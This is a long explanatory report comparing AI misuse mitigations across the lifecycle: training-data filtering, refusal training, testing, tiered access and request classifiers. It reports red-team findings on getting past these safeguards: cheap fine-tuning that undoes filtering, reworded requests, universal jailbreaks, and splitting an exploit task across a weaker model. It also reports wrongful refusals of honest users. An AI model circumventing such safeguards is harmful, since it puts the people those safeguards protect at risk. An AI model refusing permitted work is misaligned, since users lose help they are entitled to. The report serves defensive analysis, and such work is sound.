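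The list gives no stage automatic priority, but it does include treating a risk at its source. Runyan and Baker, in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage*, value the first strategy because it makes people ask whether a hazard has to exist. They mention all-terrain vehicles and certain handguns as products that society could decide not to make. The same question applies to some abilities of AI models, and only someone who acts early can decide not to create them.

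The comparison with cars is limited in two ways. Unlike ice on a road, a criminal stopped by a filter can reword the request or move to another model, so a late barrier may lose its effect faster than an airbag does. Medical care after a crash also depends on the damage being limited and rescuers arriving in time. If a harm could spread to many countries before anyone responded, the last phase would offer much less protection, and a planner would have reason to put more of the effort into the earlier ones.

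### An example with invented figures

Suppose that criminals make 100 attempts a year to cause a certain harm with the help of one AI model. All the figures here are invented. In 80 attempts, the criminals use the developer's hosted service, and in the other 20 they run a copy of the model's weights on their own computers. An attempt succeeds only if three things happen. The model must give real help (probability 0.5), the criminal must manage the remaining steps (0.2), and defences in the outside world must fail to stop the attempt (0.5). The expected number of harms a year is

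100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5.

Halving any one of the three probabilities reduces the harms to 2.5, because the probabilities are multiplied together. Halving the model's helpfulness during training therefore has the same effect as halving the chance that outside defences fail. When every step is necessary for harm to occur, a measure has no advantage just because it comes early.

Results differ when measures affect different attempts. Suppose the developer could put a filter on its service that stops 90% of hosted attempts. That would leave 8 hosted attempts and all 20 with copied weights, and these 28 attempts would lead to 1.4 harms. It could instead filter the training data, so that the model lacks the relevant knowledge and 70% of all attempts fail, however the criminals reach the model. That would leave 30 attempts and 1.5 harms, so the later measure, the service filter, is slightly better.

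If criminals divide their attempts equally between the service and copied weights, the result changes:

| Measure | Harms a year, with 80 hosted attempts and 20 with copied weights | Harms a year, with 50 of each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Service filter | 1.4 | 2.75 |
| Training-data filter | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both, failing independently | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Both, when the service filter already stops everything the data filter would | 0.7 | 1.0 |

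The service filter reaches only hosted attempts, so its overall effect is its success rate multiplied by the hosted share. It is more effective than the data filter when that product is greater than 0.7. With a success rate of 0.9, the hosted share must exceed about 78%. A share of 80% is barely enough, and a developer would rarely know the real share precisely enough to be sure which filter was better.

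The calculation also assumes that criminals give up when the service refuses them. The service filter stops 72 hosted attempts. If two of the people behind those attempts switched to copied weights instead, each filter would leave 1.5 harms. If half of them switched, the service filter would leave 3.2 harms, more than twice as many as the data filter. The data filter avoids this problem if the criminals use copies of the same model, but not if they move to another company's model.

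The last two rows of the table concern layered mitigations, meaning several measures against the same harm. If the two filters fail independently, the data filter stops 70% of the hosted attempts that get past the service filter, and 2.4 hosted attempts remain. If the service filter already stops everything the data filter would have stopped, 8 remain, and the data filter helps only against copied weights.

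Two layers of mitigation are likely to miss the same cases when they share a weakness. A developer might use one list of dangerous topics both to clean the training data and to train the service's filter. If the list leaves out a topic, both layers miss it, and multiplying their separate failure rates underestimates how often both fail. Two measures that rely on different information, such as the content of a request and the payment history of an account, are more likely to catch each other's mistakes, although a tester would have to check this by attacking both together.

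### Six criteria for comparing places

The example is mainly about how many attempts a measure reaches. A real choice also involves honest users, mistakes and changes over time. The table compares the two filters on six criteria that cover most of what matters, none of which is how early a measure acts.

| Criterion | Question | Filter on training data | Filter on a hosted service |
|---|---|---|---|
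| Coverage | Which routes to the harm does it reach? | Every copy of the model | The developer's own service |
| Precision | How much honest use does it hinder? | Takes the knowledge away from everyone | Can consider the request and the customer, but raises false alarms |
| Durability | How well does it last against people who try to get round it? | Stays with the weights | Has no effect on a copy run elsewhere |
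| Knowledge available | What do the people deciding know at that point? | Little about the finished model or its users | Real requests and real abuse |
| Reversibility | How cheaply can they correct a mistake? | New training | A change of settings |
| Control | Who is able to apply it? | Whoever trains the model | Whoever runs the service |

A mitigation's coverage should include routes to the harm that do not involve the model. Suppose hackers attack hospitals, some with the help of this model, some with another model and some without any model. Better security at the hospitals works against all three groups, which is one reason some researchers want to put more of the defences downstream, outside the AI system.

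On precision, Janjeva and colleagues are only partly right to expect that action at the source will hinder innovation less. This holds when nobody has a legitimate use for what the developer removes, such as private phone numbers in the training data. It fits badly when the same knowledge is useful to both a poisoner and a doctor treating poisoning, because a developer cleaning data cannot know who will ask. A filter on the service has better information, but it has to pick out a few criminals among many honest users. If honest users sent a million requests a year and the filter wrongly stopped one in 1,000, it would stop 1,000 honest requests along with the 72 malicious ones from the example, so 93% of its refusals would be mistakes.

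Durability depends partly on how many people have to cooperate. Baker and Haddon preferred passive protection, such as clean public water, which works without any effort by the people it protects. Active protection, such as telling people to boil their own water, works only if they keep doing it. In one American community, viewers on one of two television cables repeatedly saw a professionally made seat belt campaign, but belt use did not rise. Warning lights and buzzers in 1972 cars had no substantial effect either, because most people found ways around them. In 1974 cars that would not start until the people in front had fastened their belts, about half the drivers wore them, compared with a quarter in other cars.

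A filter on training data is passive in this sense because the companies that build on the model do not have to do anything. A rule requiring each company to install its own safeguard is active, so some will forget the safeguard or switch it off. But a data filter can fail, as Campos and colleagues describe, when a user supplies the missing documents in a long conversation. Experiments on data filtering can measure how much protection remains after that.

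Before training, a developer does not know exactly what the model will be able to do or who will use it, so it cannot target a measure accurately. Janjeva and colleagues see this ignorance as a reason to act early, since a general measure on the model can help with harms that nobody predicted. Both points are reasonable. Early measures suit dangers that developers know well and can recognise in data, or dangers so broad that developers need not know the details, while late measures suit dangers that appear only when the model is used.

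Early planning can still help a developer choose a late measure, as the invented figures show. Suppose the developer will tolerate at most two harms a year. With 80 hosted attempts, the service filter has to stop at least 75% of them, and the developer can test whether it does after training. With 50 hosted attempts, even a perfect service filter would leave 2.5 harms, so the developer would know before training that it needed a measure that also reached copied weights. Campos and colleagues want companies to make this kind of calculation in advance. Its weak point is the estimate of how criminals will reach the model, because the developer has to make it before the model has any users.

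Measures that are hard for a criminal to undo are often hard for the developer to undo too. If a developer keeps some knowledge out of training, a criminal cannot easily restore it, but neither can the developer if doctors complain that they need it. The developer could loosen a filter the same day. A developer that is unsure whether a measure is right therefore has a reason to try it late in the lifecycle, where mistakes are easier to correct, and to move it into training once it has worked well. This order is risky when the harm cannot be undone, because the harm may happen during the trial.

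A person can use only the options they control, and control depends on legal authority as well as technical access. In 1974, US safety standards for cars did not apply to cars that American companies sold abroad, so the same manufacturer could build a safer car for one market than for another. Baker and Haddon also criticised expecting drivers to make up for badly designed vehicles and roads. For example, a building that blocks the view at a junction may cause a crash for which everyone blames the driver, who has no power to remove it. A hospital with a legal duty to correct someone else's training data would likewise be held responsible for something it had no power to change.

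How much each criterion matters depends on the harm, so the criteria can't be combined into a single score. For a stolen or published model that could help someone make a biological weapon, coverage and durability matter most, and both are better served by measures in training. For a shop's chatbot that gives rude answers, precision and reversibility matter more, and the shop can deal with the problem by changing the chatbot's instructions.

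### What experts prefer

Few researchers have compared mitigations across stages by measuring their effects, but some have asked experts what they expect to work. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 76 people with expertise in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They asked how effective and how technically feasible each of 27 mitigations from the literature would be, and which combination of measures the experts would choose.

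The experts thought that many of the 27 would work. Three stood out, with more than 60% of experts agreeing that they would be effective in each of four areas of risk, and each appeared in more than 40% of the preferred combinations. Sorted by stage, they are:

- Before release: an assessment of the risks before deployment.
- Before release: an audit of the model by an independent third party.
- During use: reports of safety incidents and the sharing of security information.

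Two of the three mitigations come before release, which gives some support for acting early. But none of the three changes the training data or the model, and the experts did not settle on a single stage. Their preferences are also opinions about expected effects, which are weaker evidence than measurements. People who work on AI safety may rate audits highly because audits are familiar to them.

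All three measures produce information, which makes harm less likely only if someone acts on it. If an audit finds a dangerous ability, for example, the developer still has to choose whether to retrain the model, filter the service or cancel the release.

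## What can be done in data collection and training?

A developer has four main ways to reduce risk before it releases a model. It can clean the training data, filter dangerous knowledge out of that data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and test the model. Cleaning and filtering affect what the model learns, refusal training affects how it responds, and testing affects only what the developer knows about the model.

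### Choosing and cleaning data

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of Beam, a language model, cleaned its training text. They took the typical steps of removing duplicate and near-duplicate passages, sensitive personal details and sexual content. Removing duplicates helps because a model memorises repeated passages more easily, and attackers can sometimes reconstruct memorised text. Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative AI Models*, a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, that such attacks can expose company secrets as well as personal data.

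This kind of cleaning removes text that is unwanted for general reasons. It does not target a particular dangerous ability, and Beam's developers leave filters for individual harms to future work.

Developers also discard text that they consider badly written or uninformative, but they may do less of this in future. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) found that large models with enough training tolerate low-quality text and even benefit from it. The paper did not study safety, but if developers respond by keeping more of the internet, they will also keep harmful material that the quality filters used to remove, and they will need a separate safety filter to catch it.

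### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

To filter out dangerous knowledge, a developer scores documents for dangerous content, deletes those above a threshold and pretrains the model on the rest. Researchers usually test the method on harmless knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind.

The best-known experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by the non-profit group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers used a language model to extract technical terms from scientific papers on subjects related to biological weapons. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. In the strict version, the researchers deleted all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% of a shorter final phase with more scientific text. In a looser version, a second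 AI model reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase and kept some, so only 4.96% of that phase's documents were deleted. Even when the second model reviewed both phases, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They tested the models on biology questions with four possible answers, using two formats. In one, the prompt listed all four answers together. In the other, the model rated each answer separately, which made it harder to guess by comparing them. Random guessing scores 25% in both.

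| Training data | Answers shown together | Answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Looser filter in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

With the strict filter, the model did no better than guessing when it rated each answer separately. When the answers were shown together, it kept more than half of its lead over guessing. Its scores on general tests of school and university subjects, common sense and reading hardly changed.

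A week later, Anthropic published a similar experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a small model to recognise harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and deleted the documents it scored above a threshold. They then pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples for each. On questions about dangerous knowledge, accuracy was 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it. Since guessing gives 25%, filtering cut the model's margin over chance by a third. Tests of prose, code and general knowledge showed no significant loss. But the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points better than guessing, so the experiment is weak evidence about models with far more of this dangerous knowledge.

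Deleting whole documents is crude, because a page about farming may contain one sentence on a disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the related field of biology. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to guessing on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly reduced their performance in biology and had no measurable effect in more distant subjects.

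The filter depends on labels that mark which tokens are medical. Rathi and Radford's best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and when they deliberately added labeling errors, even small increases made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by deleting anything that might be medical, but in their experiments that also made the models worse at everything else.

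### How long the effect lasts

Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it on the material that was filtered out, so filtering matters most for models that people can download. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models by training them further on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models resisted for 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores on biology questions, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

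Casper told the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Later work makes that claim look too strong. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of the *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuning runs needs about 10 hours on one high-end chip, and that anyone with suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had already conceded that 10,000 steps is not very many. They thought the main obstacle would be the data. Experts had spent more than $200,000 making the test questions and document collections for their experiment, and a collection of truly dangerous material might be harder to make.

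Developers of biological models already filter their training data. The makers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. In the largest, filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins by 0.124 and left predictions for other proteins unchanged. The loss varied widely between viruses. Most of it was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while the correlation fell by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the model's general performance on viral proteins for $47 to $79 of computing time.

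Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen the filter. They removed the 20% of their training text that was most strongly medical. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed text for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They measured how many tokens of medical papers an attacker would need to bring each model back to the unfiltered model's level on such papers. For models with 1.03 billion weights, this took about 100,000 tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million, about 20 times as many, after filtering with the extra steps. General performance barely changed. But 2.09 million tokens is still only about one ten-thousandth of the text used in pretraining.

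These numbers are far below the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, which it can get better at by learning their style, while O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. The models also differed in size. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering lasted much longer than safeguards applied after pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi did not compare the two separately, but adding such a safeguard to their largest filtered model raised the number of tokens an attacker needed from only about 100,000 to about 150,000. In both experiments, someone with the right documents and a small budget could still undo the protection.

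### What a filter leaves behind

People can supply the knowledge a filtered model lacks by putting it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summaries. Circuit breaking made the models fail even with the summaries, but no combination of safeguards resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, raises the same problem for models with search tools, which can find the missing knowledge themselves.

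O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document could also read it without the model. This is a fair answer when the document contains clear instructions, but a weaker one when the document is hard to understand or to combine with others, because the model can still help with that. How much a filter protects therefore depends on whether criminals lack information or the skill to use it.

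Much dangerous knowledge is also useful. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, filtering out medicine without any suppression also made answers to biology questions worse, by about a third as much as answers to medical ones. Chen, Tucker and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly harmed performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford suggest that a company could give the public a filtered model and verified users a complete one. Most of the effect of filtering came early in pretraining, so a developer that kept the deleted documents could train the missing material back into a filtered model without starting again.

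Many harms don't require special knowledge. The groups behind the fake accounts that OpenAI reported in 2024 needed only fluent writing and help with code, and a developer could filter out those abilities only by making the model bad at writing and coding. Filtering has the same problem with fraud, because a fraudster's letters use the same words and facts as honest ones.

### Training a model to refuse

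Refusal training takes place after pretraining. The developer collects harmful requests, pairs them with refusals or has people rank refusals above helpful answers, and fine-tunes the model on these examples together with ordinary requests that it should answer. Beam's developers did refusal training on one copy of their model, trained another copy for ability, and then trained the final model to imitate both.

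Developers can use safety fine-tuning against harms that need only ordinary abilities, because a model that writes good letters can still learn to refuse to write a fraudulent one. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this training as often a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Users can sometimes get past it by rewording a request, and people with the model's weights can remove it with a little more fine-tuning.

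Some researchers thought that filtering would make refusal training harder, since a model might have to know what a dangerous request looks like to turn it down. Rathi and Radford tested this with medicine by fine-tuning their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everyday ones. The model with token filtering refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and hardly ever refused everyday ones. The model with document filtering refused everyday questions almost as often as health questions, which would make it useless as an assistant.

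Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model simply learned to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is a coarse distinction. In a separate test, filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to have them allow one filtered subject and refuse another.

The results are different for toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained on data without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data, even after safety training. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can show without specialized knowledge. They have not tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a developer should keep instructions for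 weapons out of the data but leave some hostile text in, and teach the model how to respond to it.

### Testing before release

Testing combines fixed sets of questions with red teaming, and it produces scores and a list of failures.

On the full set of biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues started from, someone who always chose the longest answer would score 46%. A developer that took such a score as evidence of dangerous knowledge would be partly measuring the question writers' habits. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer without seeing it, which left 868.

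Test documents can also differ from real training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues used examples written by a language model to compare several ways of recognising harmful documents. The best method, which prompted a large model with a set of rules, scored 0.96 out of 1. Yet when they added it as a second check on real training data, the trained model's dangerous knowledge rose slightly instead of falling. Only a full pretraining experiment revealed the problem, and few developers can afford to run one for every design choice.

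Rare failures are easy to miss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives dangerous help in one of every 10,000 harmful conversations. The chance that 1,000 test conversations show no failure at all is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90.

If a model fails in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, testers would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one failure. If criminals later had 100,000 conversations with it, the model would help in 10 of them on average. Skilled testers need fewer conversations because they look where failures are likely, but O'Brien and colleagues stress that testers' attacks show only the minimum a determined attacker could achieve.

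A test is therefore more informative if the testers have the same options as an attacker. For a filtered model, that means asking it questions, fine-tuning it on the missing subject and giving it relevant documents. If the model still cannot help with that subject after such attacks, its developer has strong evidence for a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated step. This evidence covers only the model, however. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) criticises current tests because they examine either models or finished applications and miss the components in between and how they affect one another.

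The table judges the four measures by the six criteria from the comparison of filters.

| Criterion | Cleaning data | Filtering dangerous knowledge | Refusal training | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Leaks of private data and some offensive output, in every copy | Harms that need rare knowledge, in every copy | Most kinds of request, until someone changes the weights | Whatever testers think to look for |
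| Precision | Good for private data, poorer for matters of taste | Poor where the knowledge is also useful | Can take the request into account, but refuses some honest users | Restricts nobody by itself |
| Durability | Lasts as long as nobody adds the data back | Survives ordinary fine-tuning, but costs little to undo with the right data | A few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo it | Results expire when the model or its tools change |
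| Knowledge available | Kinds of text nobody needs | Dangerous subjects, but not the model's later abilities | The model's actual answers | The finished model, but not its future users |
| Reversibility | Further training | Further training, if the developer kept the documents | Further fine-tuning | Nothing to reverse |
| Control | Whoever trains the model | Whoever trains the model | The developer and anyone who fine-tunes the model | The developer, or an auditor with access |

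Refusal training may fail when someone rewords a request. Filtering the training data still works in that case, but it does nothing about fraud, which refusal training can deal with. A developer worried about both biological weapons and fraud therefore needs both measures. The developer should test them together, because document filtering harmed refusal training in Rathi and Radford's experiment.

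### How upstream defects spread

Long before the debate about general-purpose models, researchers studied how mistakes made early in a project cause harm later. Harini Suresh and John Guttag of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set out seven sources of harm in machine learning in a framework published in 2021. Three of them arise while people produce data:

- The world that the data describe may already be unjust.
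- The data may leave out some groups of people.
- The data may record a poor substitute for what matters, such as arrests in place of crimes.

The other four arise when developers build and use a model. They may fit one model to groups that differ, choose a training goal that widens the gaps between groups, test on unrepresentative people, or use the model for something it was not built for. Adding more data alone may therefore leave several of the causes in place.

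Also in 2021, Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 people who worked on AI in India, the United States, and East and West Africa, in fields where mistakes are costly, such as health. They found that neglected data problems led to further problems downstream, which they called data cascades, and that 92% of interviewees had experienced at least one. Data work had low status, so teams hurried through it and often discovered the consequences only after the system was in use.

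General-purpose models have given such defects new ways to spread. *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), which is also based on interviews with practitioners, covers kinds of data that earlier studies did not have to consider, such as text written by models and scores that models give to other models. The models that give these scores have their own biases, and a developer that trains on the scores can pass those biases on. Several developers may also rely on the same source. *Model Maps* (2026) traces the ancestry of three families of models, Nemotron 3, SmolLM3 and OLMo 3, and lists the datasets, websites and models that recur most often. A fault in one of these shared sources could reach products whose makers have never dealt with one another.

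Upstream safeguards can also cause problems downstream. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) gives the example of a shop that buys a customer-service chatbot. The underlying model's developer trained it to avoid certain subjects, so the chatbot refuses reasonable questions about cleaning products or BB guns that the shop sells. The developer decided how precisely to target those refusals without knowing about the shop, but the decision affects the shop's customers.

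Improvements pass downstream less reliably. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) studied a model whose developer had trained it to treat groups of people fairly. A company that fine-tuned the model could undo the fairness, but only by sacrificing other goals, and the original developer's choice also limited the balance of accuracy and fairness the company could reach. A developer therefore cannot promise that a property it trained into a model will survive in every application, and its customers may not be able to replace that property freely.

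Downstream developers could plan for such effects if they knew what had happened upstream. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, out of the pretraining data for its open-weight model. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers that mention such filters explains precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. If a hospital group built an assistant on a filtered model and found that it summarised letters about infectious diseases badly, the group could not tell without those details whether to rewrite its instructions, supply the missing medical text itself or choose another model.

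## What can be done at release and while the system is in use?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can check every request before the model processes it and every answer before the user reads it. It can also link each request to an account. A developer that publishes a model for download loses most of these controls.

The table lists seven measures that act on the AI system itself, as opposed to defences elsewhere in society.

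| Measure | What the operator knows | What the operator can stop | When it is too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | How early users fare with the model | Wide exposure to a flaw that early users find | When only criminals would have found the flaw |
| Access levels | Who the applicant is and what work they do | Use of the riskiest abilities by strangers | When an approved user, or a thief with that user's account, turns to crime |
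| Classifiers on requests and answers | The text of the exchange | One harmful answer, before the user reads it | When each request looks harmless separately |
| Monitoring and closing accounts | Patterns across many conversations | Further use by the same people | When the harm comes before anyone notices the pattern |
| Limits on tools and permissions | What the application is for | Actions outside that purpose | When the harmful action is one the work requires |
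| Human approval | The proposed action and its context | An action before it takes effect | When the reviewer approves without checking |
| Withdrawal of a model | Evidence from all of the above | All further use on the operator's servers | When users already have the help, or can get it from another model |

### Who gets which abilities

OpenAI combined staged release with access levels for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship language model of September 2026. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release began, OpenAI called Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability under its own safety rules. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. A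 spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but the company declined to name them.

Astra's other abilities reached users much faster. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity work, got the model first, and that paying customers and software developers were to follow within days. Even this short delay annoyed users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for it, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

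OpenAI planned to widen access to the cybersecurity functions after watching how the model performed among the testers. Such a trial can show how often the safeguards interrupt honest work and whether the model is useful to defenders. It shows much less about how criminals would use the model, because OpenAI chose the testers for their trustworthiness. The company depends on red teaming to learn about criminal use.

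Access had changed again by November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reported that OpenAI was offering a new model to a limited number of Daybreak-tier customers for simulated attacks. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* describes the model as a version of Astra trained to stay within the targets a researcher has permission to test. OpenAI also added identity and account security requirements and closer monitoring.

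Some security researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue, the tier for defenders, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Overly strict limits can therefore weaken defenders more than attackers.

Anthropic went further in separating a model from its safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, as one model with identical weights. Fable is for general use, and its safeguards block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted people and organisations. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain US organisations could use Mythos at first. Other business customers could benefit from it indirectly through Claude Security, an application that scans their code and suggests repairs for a person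 to review.

Five weeks later, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 to more security professionals and replaced its earlier arrangements with three levels of access (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). It also tested the safeguards for each level using another model, Claude Opus 5.5, which attempted each of ten challenges five times. Each challenge required the model to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several steps. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the rules and results for the first three rows.

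| Access | Who can have it | Work it allows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Anyone | Reviewing code, repairing known flaws, looking for flaws in one's own source code | Safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request |
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Also investigating incidents and analysing malicious software | Safeguards blocked 46 attempts at some point; 4 succeeded |
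| Red Team | Approved organisations only | Also simulated attacks on systems they have permission to test | Safeguards blocked none; 34 succeeded |
| Specialized | A few organisations that Anthropic vets with the US government | Also tests of systems such as power grids and flight software | Not tested separately |

At the Red Team level, the model succeeded 68% of the time. With no safeguards, it succeeded 67.6% of the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Anthropic still blocks some actions at this level, such as deploying ransomware, but the safeguards made no difference in this test. Safety then depends on admitting the right organisations, protecting their accounts and monitoring what they do. At the Defense level, which is meant only for defensive work, 4 of 50 attacks still succeeded.

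These trials illustrate how mitigations can be more precise during use. The same model can refuse a stranger's request and help a hospital's security team with an identical one. Anthropic explains that the riskiest legitimate work, such as simulated attacks, differs from crime in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Developers don't have this information when they filter training data, so filtering would remove the skill for both the stranger and the security team.

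The loss could be large. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that organisations with early access to Mythos models found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026. The number comes from Anthropic's survey of some of these organisations, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency used OpenAI's models to identify four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and that fixes exist for all four.

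### Checking requests and answers

A classifier here is a program, usually a smaller AI model, that estimates whether a request or an answer is harmful. Anthropic trains its "constitutional classifiers" on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. The rules might permit help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making chemical weapons. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. The table gives Anthropic's published results, newest first.

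| Classifiers | Harmful use blocked | Legitimate requests refused | Added computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, cybersecurity (September 2026) | Nearly all harmful examples in Anthropic's own test; outside testers found no universal jailbreak | Fewer than with Fable 5, more than with Opus 5 | No figure |
| Fable 5 after retraining, cybersecurity (July 2026) | Over 99% of attempts with one reported technique | More than before retraining | No figure |
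| Second generation, mainly chemical and biological weapons (January 2026) | One serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts | 0.05% | About 1% |
| First generation, the same field (January 2025) | Cut the success of attacks from 86% to 4.4% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 23.7% |

The first generation used one classifier for requests and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured an increase in wrongful refusals of 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, on 5,000 conversations chosen at random from Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic also offered outsiders a reward for breaking the system, and they found one universal jailbreak, a technique that works for many different harmful requests.

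Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes an improved classifier that examines each answer together with its question, because an answer can look innocent on its own. In tests with human attackers, this cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but increased the computing required by 50%. Anthropic then added a first check, called a probe, that needs much less computing. The probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. It examines every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the classifier.

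The saving is easy to see with invented figures. If an expensive check adds 40% to the cost of an exchange, but only 2 exchanges in 100 need it, the average added cost is

0.40 × 0.02 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

The probe can also afford many false alarms, because a false alarm leads to a second check and not straight to a refusal.

The results for the two generations measure different things, so they can't give a single rate of improvement. The 4.4% is the share of attacks that succeeded in an automated test, while the later figure counts serious weaknesses that human testers found in more than 1,700 hours of work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports that no attack obtained answers to all eight of the test's target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. That is strong evidence against a universal jailbreak, but an attack that obtained seven answers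 would not have counted as one. Anthropic did both sets of tests on its own system.

The earlier invented example had a million honest requests a year and 72 malicious ones stopped. A wrongful refusal rate of 0.05% would stop 500 of the honest requests, so about seven in eight refusals would be mistakes. A rate of 0.38% would stop 3,800 honest requests.

Developers can reduce the harm from such mistakes. When its classifiers flag a request, Fable 5.1 usually hands it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the same arrangement for certain requests to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the copying of models. The user may still get a useful answer without gaining access to the dangerous ability.

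Anthropic also blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless, a practice it calls a safety margin. A wider margin catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more honest programmers. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 larger than for any earlier model. A developer that does not know its users may need a wide margin, but can narrow it after verifying them.

Outside tests of Fable 5.1 showed that a check on a single conversation can miss an attack when part of the work is done elsewhere. Trajectory Labs, a testing company under contract to Anthropic, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get the model to produce a working attack on software with a known flaw. It never succeeded with Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, it succeeded with the help of a second, weaker model, after asking Fable 5.1 only for work that looked harmless or defensive. Anthropic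 expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable's help, which would mean the danger in this case was small. But the classifiers had no access to the work that the testers did outside Fable.

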